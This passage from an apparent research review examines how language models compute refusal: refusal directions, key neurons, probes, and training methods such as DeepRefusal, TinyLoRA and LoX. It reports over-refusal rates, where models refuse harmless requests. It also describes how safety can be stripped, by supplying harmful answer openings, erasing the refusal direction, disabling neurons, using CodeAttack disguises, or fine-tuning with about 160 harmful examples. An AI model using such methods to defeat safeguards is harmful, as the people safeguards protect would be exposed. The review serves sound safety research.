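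Overwriting the model's decision gives more direct evidence. The researchers took the final turns of 104 held-out attacks, replaced the model's assessment and decision with their own, and let it write the reply. When they forced "REFUSE", both models replied safely every time, even before training. When they forced "COMPLY", safety dropped sharply in the untrained models, but the trained models stayed far safer. The trained Llama model was almost as safe as when it made its own decision. Training had evidently changed how the models write replies as well as which decision they choose.

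This protection has limits. When the researchers forced a refusal decision and then supplied the first words of a harmful reply, the untrained models quickly became unsafe. The trained Llama model stayed safe much longer, but training gave Qwen little extra protection. The written decision therefore has some of the same weakness as an ordinary refusal opening.

### Recognising harm without acting on it

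Both methods suggest that a model's recognition of harm goes deeper than its refusals. Recognition here means that the hidden states contain usable information about whether a text is harmful. If so, a small change can produce safe behaviour by connecting this information to an action, as the argument for shallow safety training requires.

The best evidence comes from experiments that alter hidden states. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in hidden-state space for harmfulness and another for refusal. They gave models a harmless instruction followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions but generally left their answer about harm at "No". As in the experiments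 with the probe, fine-tuning that removed refusals had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

Zhao and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation of Any-Depth Alignment. They found that hidden states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful at the last token of a user's instruction, but by whether the model was going to refuse at the marker tokens after it. A probe at the header might therefore detect an approaching refusal more than a judgement of harm. But it can't be detecting only an approaching refusal, because on the DeepSeek model the probe caught nearly every harmful answer even though Rethinking often failed to produce a refusal.

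Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a similar gap in several reasoning models with poor safety, including DeepSeek's. Their probe's estimate of the chance of refusal stayed high during the model's reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end it. They trained the probe on harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so it could have detected harmfulness as well as refusal, but in either case the signal was present shortly before the model complied.

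*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to distrust probes. The probes it tested classified requests from familiar datasets with more than 98% accuracy, but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests and kept the wording, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious, but mostly classified them correctly once they were paraphrased. The probes had learned phrases and sentence patterns that happened to accompany harmful requests in the training data.

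This undermines high probe accuracy as evidence that models recognise harm. Models may still have the information, since a classifier will use a shortcut if its training data contains one. The experiments of Zhao and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they change the model's answer about harm, but the direction they used also came from sets of harmful and harmless instructions.

Where the probe reads also matters. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the user's message and read the hidden state after it. On unfamiliar datasets, this raised AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful message above a random harmless one, by up to about four percentage points. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". They do not claim that the probe reads true harmfulness.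 Their result suggests that the header may work partly because the model has to determine there what to do next, regardless of its safety training. Running the same probe on base models, which never had refusal training, would help separate this explanation from the effect of safety training.

Even a model that genuinely recognises harm may not tend to avoid it, so these experiments provide little evidence of how a model will act on that recognition.

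### What the defences assume about attackers

Both defences assume that the developer controls how the model runs. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the inserted headers and the probe, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. *ShallowDefend* assumes that attackers write only the user's turns. The attacks it tested followed fixed scripts and could not adapt to the model's replies.

A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can keep the probe outside the part of the system that customers change, but a defence in the weights lacks that protection. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter to strengthen the harmfulness and refusal signals together, which cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 43.0% to 9.2%. But attackers with access to the weights could break the defence with about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues attribute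 this weakness to how narrow the change was, which is also why the adapter did so little damage to other abilities.

Concentrating safety in one place may also give attackers a new target. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that safety decisions in many chat models rely too heavily on the marker tokens between the user's message and the answer. They regard this as a cause of successful jailbreaks and propose detaching safety from those tokens, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues do. Users of a hosted model normally can't edit the markers, but their messages affect what the model computes there. Any-Depth Alignment reduces the risk by checking again as the answer grows, when the harm is usually easier to detect.

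Reasoning models can also have a decision point that nobody designed. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In a DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome. The model refused in all 15 trials when that sentence described someone asking how to commit identity theft, but nearly always complied when it described the model trying to work out how someone might do it. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually. An attacker who controls one sentence of the reasoning would probably have less influence over such a model, but its decision would be harder to locate and check.

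For *ShallowDefend*, tampering with the decision seems less dangerous than misleading the model into making the wrong decision. A forced "COMPLY" did not undo the training, but human-written attacks still got unsafe replies from the trained Llama model 41.5% of the time. A version trained without the decision line did worse on these attacks than the original chat model, so the defence depends heavily on that line.

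Chua and colleagues found an attack that could keep models from recognising harm. Under two common kinds of jailbreak, the models showed a strong harm signal while writing the answer, even when one of the attacks had hidden the harm in the prompt. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, left only a weak signal both when the models read the prompt and when they wrote the answer. The researchers' adapter reduced CodeAttack's success rate on Llama only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Repeated checks would help little against such an attack if each one missed the harm for the same reason.

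## Refusal computed by a few internal components

The refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues added to hidden states goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. Researchers have since looked for the neurons and attention heads behind this direction, and have tried to find out whether other kinds of training would spread refusal more widely within the model.

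### The refusal direction

To compute the direction, researchers run harmful and harmless instructions through a model and record the hidden state at one layer, at one of the fixed tokens that follow the instruction. They average the hidden states in each group and subtract:

r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

If hidden states had only two numbers, group averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give r = (2, 0), so only the first number would separate the groups. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate for r. Researchers test each candidate by adding it, which should make the model refuse harmless requests, and by removing it, which should stop the model from refusing harmful ones. They keep the candidate that performs best on these tests.

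Erasing the chosen direction from the hidden states made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had refused, with little effect on their other abilities. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeated the experiment on four models and got the same result, while erasing a random direction changed nothing. Because researchers pick each direction for its effect on refusal, these experiments show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that a model has only one such direction.

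The direction is closely tied to the opening words of a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) converted it into token scores in three small models. The top tokens included "Regret" and "Alas" for a Gemma model and "I" for a Llama model. Adding the direction made the Gemma and Qwen models begin with a refusal phrase every time. Token depth and component concentration may therefore partly measure the same internal signal, which selects the first words.

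Later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request is unsafe or because it is too vague. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a shared core of internal features, with further features that affect the style of each kind of refusal. If they are right, a model can have many refusal directions and still have something close to a single control for refusal.

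Some models don't seem to have even that. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that switched off refusal in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The best candidate changed only 4% of refusals while leaving the text coherent. In the same model, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the decision to refuse settled gradually. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found no compact set of components that carried refusal in the models it tested, and heavier safety training had not produced one.

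### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

A direction shows that a hidden state contains a refusal signal, but not which parts of the model put it there. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, developed a cheap way to search for the feed-forward neurons responsible. They start from the scores a model gives to possible first tokens:

F = (average score of refusing tokens, such as "Sorry") − (average score of agreeing tokens, such as "Sure")

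A positive F means that the model is about to refuse. They then run each harmful request through the model twice, once as written and once with letters swapped in the key words, which makes the model less likely to recognise the harm. For each neuron n they compute

importance = c_n × Δa_n

where c_n is how strongly the neuron's output pushes F up or down, and Δa_n is how much its activity changes between the two runs. With invented numbers, a neuron with c_n = 0.5 whose activity falls by 4 scores −2. A neuron that reacts just as strongly but has c_n = 0.01 scores only −0.04. The product therefore picks out neurons that both react to the harmful words and affect the choice between refusing and agreeing. It is only an estimate, so Liu and colleagues checked it by disabling the top-ranked neurons.

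Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, has 350,208 feed-forward neurons. The 50 that scored highest were all in the last seven of its 36 layers. Disabling them cut F by 64% on the 16 requests used to find them and by 57% on 200 new requests. Disabling 50 random neurons in the same layers changed F by 0.2%. When Liu and colleagues copied the 50 neurons' activity from harmful requests into six harmless ones, the model refused all six.

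A large fall in F does not necessarily mean that the model gives harmful answers. When Liu and colleagues disabled the neurons, about 80% of the model's answers to 520 harmful requests changed.

| Change in the answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| From a stock refusal to a warning that the act is illegal or unethical, with no instructions | 296 |
| From a stock refusal to a hedged or unclear answer | 96 |
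| To a firmer refusal, on requests about suicide | 7 |
| From a stock refusal to a harmful answer | 3 |

In a typical case, the answer changed from "I'm unable to assist with that request" to a warning that breaking into someone's computer is illegal and can have serious legal consequences. The three harmful answers all concerned cybersecurity and still contained disclaimers. Counting only three harmful answers understates the concern, because some of the 96 unclear answers began as an article or story on the harmful subject before changing course.

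Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues report that disabling the same number of neurons made the model comply with 12 of 14 requests it had refused. This is hard to reconcile with the larger test, which found only three harmful answers out of 520. The smaller test used answers of only 60 tokens, and may have counted a short answer as compliance if it lacked a stock refusal. The larger test measures harm better because it separates warnings from instructions. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer lacks stock refusal phrases, and most of the 296 warnings would meet that criterion.

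The result complicates the argument that shallow safety training is a liability. The model still gave warnings after losing its refusal phrase, so it did not behave as though it had never been trained for safety. Liu and colleagues think the warnings come from pretraining, because the model kept giving them even with 500 neurons disabled. However, the rest of its post-training could also have taught it to warn people, and disabling neurons in a chat model cannot separate these explanations. The related Qwen2.5-7B gives the pretraining explanation some support, because its base model already favoured refusing tokens, with an F of about 4 compared with about 16 in the chat model.

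Liu and colleagues also compared the weights of those two Qwen2.5 models. All the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention layers, and none involved the 50 neurons they had identified. They infer that post-training sent its safety signal through existing neurons. Training can therefore change one part of a model while the trained behaviour appears in another, so someone who inspects only the changed weights, such as those in an adapter, could miss the neurons that matter for refusal.

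### When a few neurons control a behaviour

Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Disabling 50 neurons had a large effect on refusing harmful requests and resisting false claims by the user. It had no effect on the choice of language, factual recall, step-by-step reasoning, arithmetic, tool use or writing code, although the method found neurons that reacted strongly in each case.

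They explain that a base model tends to go along with a request or a false premise, so post-training has to add something to counteract that tendency, and a few neurons can do this. Disabling them lets the old tendency return. Where training reinforced what the model already did, many parts of the model support the behaviour and no small group is essential. For a few neurons to be essential, the counteracting signal must also pass through feed-forward neurons rather than mainly through attention.

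This would explain why refusal is easier to localise than mathematics, but two positive cases in one model are weak evidence for a general rule. Deciding whether training "opposed" a tendency also takes judgement. Liu and colleagues list tool use as unopposed in a table, but describe it in the text as a case where training opposed pretraining.

Liu and colleagues' experiments on false claims show that disabling a few neurons can fix one problem while causing another that a developer may not test for. They asked the smaller Qwen3.5-2B model 30 factual questions and challenged its correct answers. It gave in 36.7% of the time, and disabling 20 neurons cut this to zero. But when false claims appeared in the question itself, disabling ten of these neurons cut the share it corrected from 51.5% to zero. Liu and colleagues think that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever it has just read,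 which helps it catch false claims in a question but also leads it to abandon correct answers when challenged.

### Three ways to train the same refusals

Most research on refusal components takes finished chat models, whose developers used different data and methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead trained three base models themselves, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They used three methods on each:

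- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used example answers without explanations.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) put an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful before each answer. GPT-4o had written the explanations.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) gave the model a better and a worse answer to each request and trained it to favour the better one.

The two fine-tuning methods used the same 16,000 everyday instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it from the same source of safety data. They describe the data as matched, but ORPO's data may have contained a much larger share of safety examples, which could explain part of its success.

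The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests and the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model refused. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 adversarial prompts. StrongREJECT contains 420, some direct and the rest disguised in six ways.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
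| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

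SFT did worst overall, since it failed to stop many attacks and caused the most over-refusal in every model. Adding reasons helped a lot against StrongREJECT but little against WildJailbreak. It also reduced over-refusal, almost to zero in Gemma.

Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction at every layer of each trained model. The SFT and ORPO directions resembled each other more than either resembled the Ra-SFT direction. They also measured the distance between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests at each layer, relative to the usual size of those states. In Llama and Qwen, this distance peaked in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO. After Ra-SFT it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak, so training on reasons had spread the refusal signal across more layers.

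A signal that is readable in many layers can still depend on one component. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a harmless request, and measured how far the model's preference moved from refusing toward complying. A value of 1 means a complete switch, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means the component had been suppressing refusal.

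By this test, Ra-SFT did not spread refusal across components. In Llama, the feed-forward network in layer 31 had an effect of 0.90, far larger than that of any other component. Single feed-forward networks also stood out in Gemma and Qwen, where the largest effects were −0.44 and −0.36. After SFT, the largest effect in Llama was −0.33, from one attention head. Effects were most even in Gemma after SFT and ORPO, where every component tested had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47.

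### Whether the results amount to a trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues want safety training to have three properties: refusal should not depend too heavily on any one type of component, steering a model toward safety should not reduce its abilities, and developers should be able to correct safety behaviour with small, local edits. They conclude that none of the methods achieves all three, and call this a trilemma.

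They judged how widely refusal is spread from the patching results, without setting a threshold for relying "too heavily" on a few components. SFT fails most clearly in Llama, where one attention head dominates. Ra-SFT fails in all three models when judged by causal effects, although it does better when judged only by where the signal is readable. ORPO does best on this property, at least in Llama and Gemma.

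To test whether safety could be separated from ability, they steered the models toward refusal and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the strongest steering reported for it. In Gemma and Qwen, they applied this steering to layers with a strong refusal signal.

| Base model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
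| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% → 0.0% | 31.5% → 4.0% | 28.5% → 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.5% → 53.0% | 43.0% → 42.5% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% → 30.0% | 64.5% → 59.0% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

The base model mattered more than the training method. Llama's scores fell sharply under all three methods, while Gemma kept its score. Llama's scores were also poor before any steering, given that guessing would give about 25%.

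To test correctability, Nguyen and colleagues steered either whole layers or single attention heads. Whole-layer steering worked fairly well in Gemma. It cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 36.0% to 17.2% on the Ra-SFT model and from 43.2% to 35.2% on the SFT model. Steering the ORPO model away from refusal cut its over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Single-head edits failed. They barely changed attack success on Gemma's SFT model, slightly increased over-refusal in its ORPO model, and made Llama's SFT model repeat one word. The researchers didn't try single-head edits on Qwen, where attention heads had little influence.

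The failures they assign to each method don't fit these measurements well. They fault Ra-SFT for the resources needed to generate its reasoning, which is not one of the three properties. They count ORPO's over-refusal as a failure to separate safety from ability, but the Gemma model trained with ORPO kept its MMLU score under steering, which also reduced its over-refusal. Its refusal was also evenly spread. It failed mainly on single-head edits, which didn't work in any of the models tested.

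"Trilemma" is therefore too strong. A trilemma requires a reason why achieving two properties rules out the third, and results from nine trained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters cannot establish one. Nguyen and colleagues tested neither a method that combines reasons with preferences nor reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, which many developers use. The measurements are also noisy. Qwen's ORPO model scored 49.5% on MMLU in one set of runs and 57.0% in another, although the steering strength was zero in both. The steering results come from single runs.

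A conflict between two of the properties has better support. If many components each contribute to refusal, changing one should have little effect because the rest make up for it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why single-head edits failed in Gemma's SFT model. If refusal were concentrated enough for a developer to correct it with one edit, an attacker could also disable it with one. Keeping the weights private would ease this conflict.

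They also claim that circuit structures "predict vulnerability profiles that standard behavioral evaluation cannot detect". Their evidence is that SFT models with influential attention heads were weak against role play and similar disguises, while Qwen was weaker against encoded text. But they found those weaknesses with an ordinary behavioural test of 60 prompts per attack type. To show that circuits predict weaknesses, they would have to use a new model's circuits to forecast its weaknesses before testing it.

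### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Developers can also train a model to keep refusing when its refusal direction is erased. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called DeepRefusal. They compute the direction once, then randomly erase it at different layers and token positions while fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests. Because the direction is often missing, the model has to learn other ways to refuse. The training also includes recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, with 20 to 25 harmful tokens before the refusal.

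Training the LoRA adapter took about 45 minutes on one GPU and used 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary ones, and 500 more to limit over-refusal. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. The second column gives the rates when the attacker computes a new refusal direction from the trained model and erases it.

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | Refusal direction erased | CodeAttack |
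|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 86.8% | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| More refusal training | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Refusal training with recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepRefusal without recovery examples | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Full DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Training on recovery examples protected the model when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, but gave little protection when the attacker erased the refusal direction. Training with the direction erased protected against that attack but did little against supplied openings. This is good evidence that refusal limited to the first few tokens and refusal that depends on a few components need separate remedies, even though the refusal direction is closely tied to the opening words. It is also evidence that both problems are distinct from update size, since one small adapter changed both how far into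 an answer refusal reached and how much it depended on one direction.

Xie and colleagues tried three other ways to construct a refusal direction, including two based on the families of directions that Wollschläger and colleagues described. Attacks using these directions succeeded at most 1.3% of the time against the trained Llama-3 model, so the training probably did more than move refusal from one easily found direction to another. But Xie and colleagues did not trace which components now produce refusals, and a more thorough search might find a new weak point.

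Results on other models were less consistent. Erasing a fresh direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B, down from 90.4%, and CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B. The protection also depended on how often training erased the direction. When training erased it with a probability of 0.3, attacks that erased the direction still defeated Llama-3's refusals 73.5% of the time. At 0.5, that rate was 3.3% in the same tests, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 23.5% to 28.5%. When training always erased the direction, the model refused 49.5% of harmless requests.

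DeepRefusal counters the claim that refusal must depend on a single direction, but not the broader claim that safety behavior installed with little training can be removed with little training. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks, which had undone much of the protection from recovery training. They also did not test whether developers can still correct a model's refusals by steering after DeepRefusal training. If spreading refusal out makes local edits less effective, the 28.5% over-refusal rate might be harder to reduce.

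### What determines how concentrated refusal is

In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue that one-direction and many-direction accounts of refusal describe two ends of a spectrum, and that a model's post-training recipe, not its architecture, determines where it falls. They studied eleven chat models by rounding off the numbers that a model stores about earlier tokens, a common way to save memory. In Mistral-7B, this removed 15.2% of refusals but worsened perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by only 3%. Some models kept their refusal signal in the parts that rounding damaged most, while others spread it more widely.

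*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that rounding disturbed the refusal direction 8.2 times as much in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, though Qwen's total rounding error was also more than four times as large. Concentrated refusal can therefore fail without any attacker, when a company tries to run a model more cheaply.

Liu and colleagues also credit the recipe, but their evidence is mixed. They divided the refusal signal added by the last layer's feed-forward network by the signal already present in the hidden state entering that layer. Disabling neurons generally had a larger effect in models with a higher ratio. Two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models from successive generations had ratios of 0.57 and 0.32, which suggests that the recipe matters. But two models from the same generation, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had ratios of 1.06 and 0.23, so the recipe cannot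 be the whole explanation.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that two Qwen3 models of different sizes behaved alike and differed from Llama, but notes that separating the effect of the training recipe from that of the model family would require testing different recipes within one family. Nguyen and colleagues came close to doing this, and found that changing the training method changed which components mattered in both Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, feed-forward networks dominated under all three methods, so the base model also had a strong influence. Architecture may matter too. Disabling 50 neurons had no effect on Google's own Gemma-2-9B chat model, which Liu and colleagues attribute to an extra normalisation step in its layers.

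The components that compute refusal are harder to locate in larger models. *How Alignment Routes* examined twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found attention heads that detect sensitive content and trigger others that strengthen the refusal signal. Single heads did each job in small models, but groups of heads across neighbouring layers shared it in large ones, where disabling one head had up to 58 times less effect. The heads involved also changed between generations of the same model family, even when behavioural benchmarks showed no difference. A developer who relies on knowing where refusal is computed would therefore have to locate it again in every new model.

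## Installing safety with a very small update

DeepRefusal changed how a model refuses by training only a small adapter. Even if researchers knew which components compute refusal, they would still need to find out how small a safety update can be and whether a small one lasts. The smallest useful updates so far were for mathematics, where researchers improved a model's scores by training 13 parameters.

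### Thirteen parameters for school mathematics

The LoRA update to a weight matrix, W′ = W + γAB, is smallest at rank 1, where A is a single column and B a single row. Even then, the number of trained parameters grows with the width of the model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of about 3 million for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

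An earlier method, LoRA-XS, gets below this by reusing directions that W already contains. A singular value decomposition rewrites W as the product UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions and Σ holds their strengths. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest directions and trains only a small r × r matrix R that recombines them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

With r = 1, this takes one number per weight matrix, or 560 for a model with 80 layers and seven matrices in each. Morris and colleagues' own method, TinyLoRA, replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

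W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and all the weight matrices can share them, so the smallest possible update is a single number.

Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and rewarded correct answers. After they trained only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, 26 bytes in total, the model solved about 91% of the test problems.

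The paper gives two different untrained scores for the same model. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain from training 15 points. In the main results table, the model scores 88.2% before training and 91.8% after, a gain of 3.6 points, and 76.0% is the untrained score of a smaller Qwen model. The average over six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, is better evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when only 13 parameters were trained, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which raised it to 55.2%.

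Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. In supervised training, the model learns to predict every word of a worked solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right, while each right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning carries at most one bit. A tiny adapter may have enough capacity for the rewards but not for the wording. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they might need less capacity than worked solutions, but Morris and colleagues did not test that.

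The result also depends on the model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) later trained ten models from four families with TinyLoRA. Training four parameters raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, by 6.9 points. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to four parameters.

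Kulkarni and colleagues also found little to gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used for the 13-parameter result. Even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed three to four times as many in training. The shorter limit could matter because Morris and colleagues suggest that a tiny update may work partly by teaching a model to write longer answers.

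These findings are about mathematics, not safety. Morris and colleagues say they may not carry over even to science or creative writing. Answers to school mathematics problems are also easy to check automatically, whereas a model has to behave safely on requests that nobody has listed.

### Counting the cost of a behaviour in bits

Researchers can use task complexity, a measure from Vergara-Browne and colleagues, as a common unit for comparing a 26-byte adapter with a prompt or a set of training examples. The task complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T using a model with weights θ.

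The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or the weights of an adapter, along with the code that applies them. For example, a program of 3,992 bits (499 bytes) raised the base model Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The complexity of scoring 34.4 given that model is therefore at most 3,992 bits. The 13 parameters of Morris and colleagues take up 208 bits, but a complete program would also need code to rebuild the adapter, and that code would probably be longer than the parameters.

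Post-training greatly lowers the complexity of reaching a high score. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. The post-training data included training problems from GSM8K and another benchmark, which may explain some of the drop. Still, the drop makes the 13-parameter result less surprising, because Morris and colleagues started from a post-trained model. Their result shows that a very small update can improve an assistant, but not that 26 bytes could turn a base model into one.

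Low complexity can support either side of the debate, because it means that a small update can produce a behaviour, whether or not anyone wants that behaviour. If refusing harmful requests has low complexity given a base model, a developer can install refusals with a small update. If answering harmful requests has low complexity given the finished chat model, an attacker can remove those refusals with a small update. The two complexities are measured from different starting models, so evidence that a small update can install safety does not by itself show that a small update can remove it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using their framework to judge open-weight releases by measuring how much access to a model shortens the program for an unsafe task.

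The measure would be better at showing that a model's safety is weak than that it is strong. Nobody can compute a task's true complexity, so researchers can only find a program that works and use its length as an upper limit. Finding a short program for an unsafe task proves that the task's complexity is low, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is high.

Task complexity also leaves out the computation needed to find the program. Training a 26-byte update with three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, and four answers to each, means scoring about 90,000 answers. Kulkarni and colleagues reduced this computation by searching without gradients. Their software proposes values for up to four parameters, loads them into the model, counts correct answers and uses the counts to choose the next values. This matched or beat reinforcement learning with about 30% of the training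 computation and no more memory than running the model requires. If the same search worked for refusals, developers could tune a model's safety on modest hardware, and other people could use the same method to weaken it.

### Refusal training with a rank-1 adapter

The closest experiments on safety use adapters far larger than TinyLoRA, though still small compared with the model. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) wanted to avoid the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal.

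Full fine-tuning made the 7B and 14B models safe but lowered their scores in mathematics, science and programming. Training a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the feed-forward layers instead avoided most of that loss. The best 7B checkpoints with the adapter scored higher than the original model on every reasoning benchmark, and their safety score was about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the adapter, the 14B model lost a little reasoning accuracy and was about as safe as with full fine-tuning.

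Xue and Mirzasoleiman then looked for the smallest adapter that worked. Raising the rank above 1 brought no benefit. An adapter on only one of the three matrices in each feed-forward network, the one that expands the hidden state, did as well as or better than an adapter on all three. Restricting it further to 16 middle layers out of 48 made results only slightly worse, but using early or late layers was noticeably worse. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, had spread its changes over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions in most layers. This is good evidence that full fine-tuning changes much more than is necessary to make a model refuse.

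Xue and Mirzasoleiman think that the extra changes interfere with the weights used for reasoning. The evidence for this is modest. The adapter's changes did overlap less with the original weights, but often only slightly, and reducing the overlap further gave small and inconsistent improvements. Excessive refusal may also explain part of the safety tax, since the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming questions, according to the paper's appendix. The safety data contained only refusals, so full fine-tuning may have taught the model to refuse too much, and a smaller update may have limited how far those refusals spread.

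Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not directly measure refusals of harmless requests. Their safety test used 310 openly harmful questions without jailbreaks. They picked the best LoRA checkpoint in each run from ten candidates, compared with five for full fine-tuning. They also did not check whether the adapter's effect survives further training, which is the main worry about a small update.

### Strengthening or freezing the safety update

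A safety update can involve few directions and still be large along each of them. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, used this to make safety training last longer. They subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the safety update ΔW, find its k strongest directions, and add that part of the update again, multiplied by α:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW)

LoX sets k by rebuilding the model with only the strongest directions of ΔW and finding the smallest number of them that brings the attack success rate within one percentage point of the aligned model's. For a Llama-2-7B model trained on 65,600 preference examples, six directions per weight matrix were enough. With α = 1.25, LoX multiplies the update along those six directions by 2.25 and leaves the rest unchanged, without further training.

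More safety data helps even without LoX. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was 33% for a model aligned with 22,500 examples and 15% for one aligned with 65,600. Another table in the paper gives 47% and 11% for the same amounts of data, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both tables show a lower rate with more data. This also fits Ji and colleagues' theory that a model loses what it learned from small datasets first.

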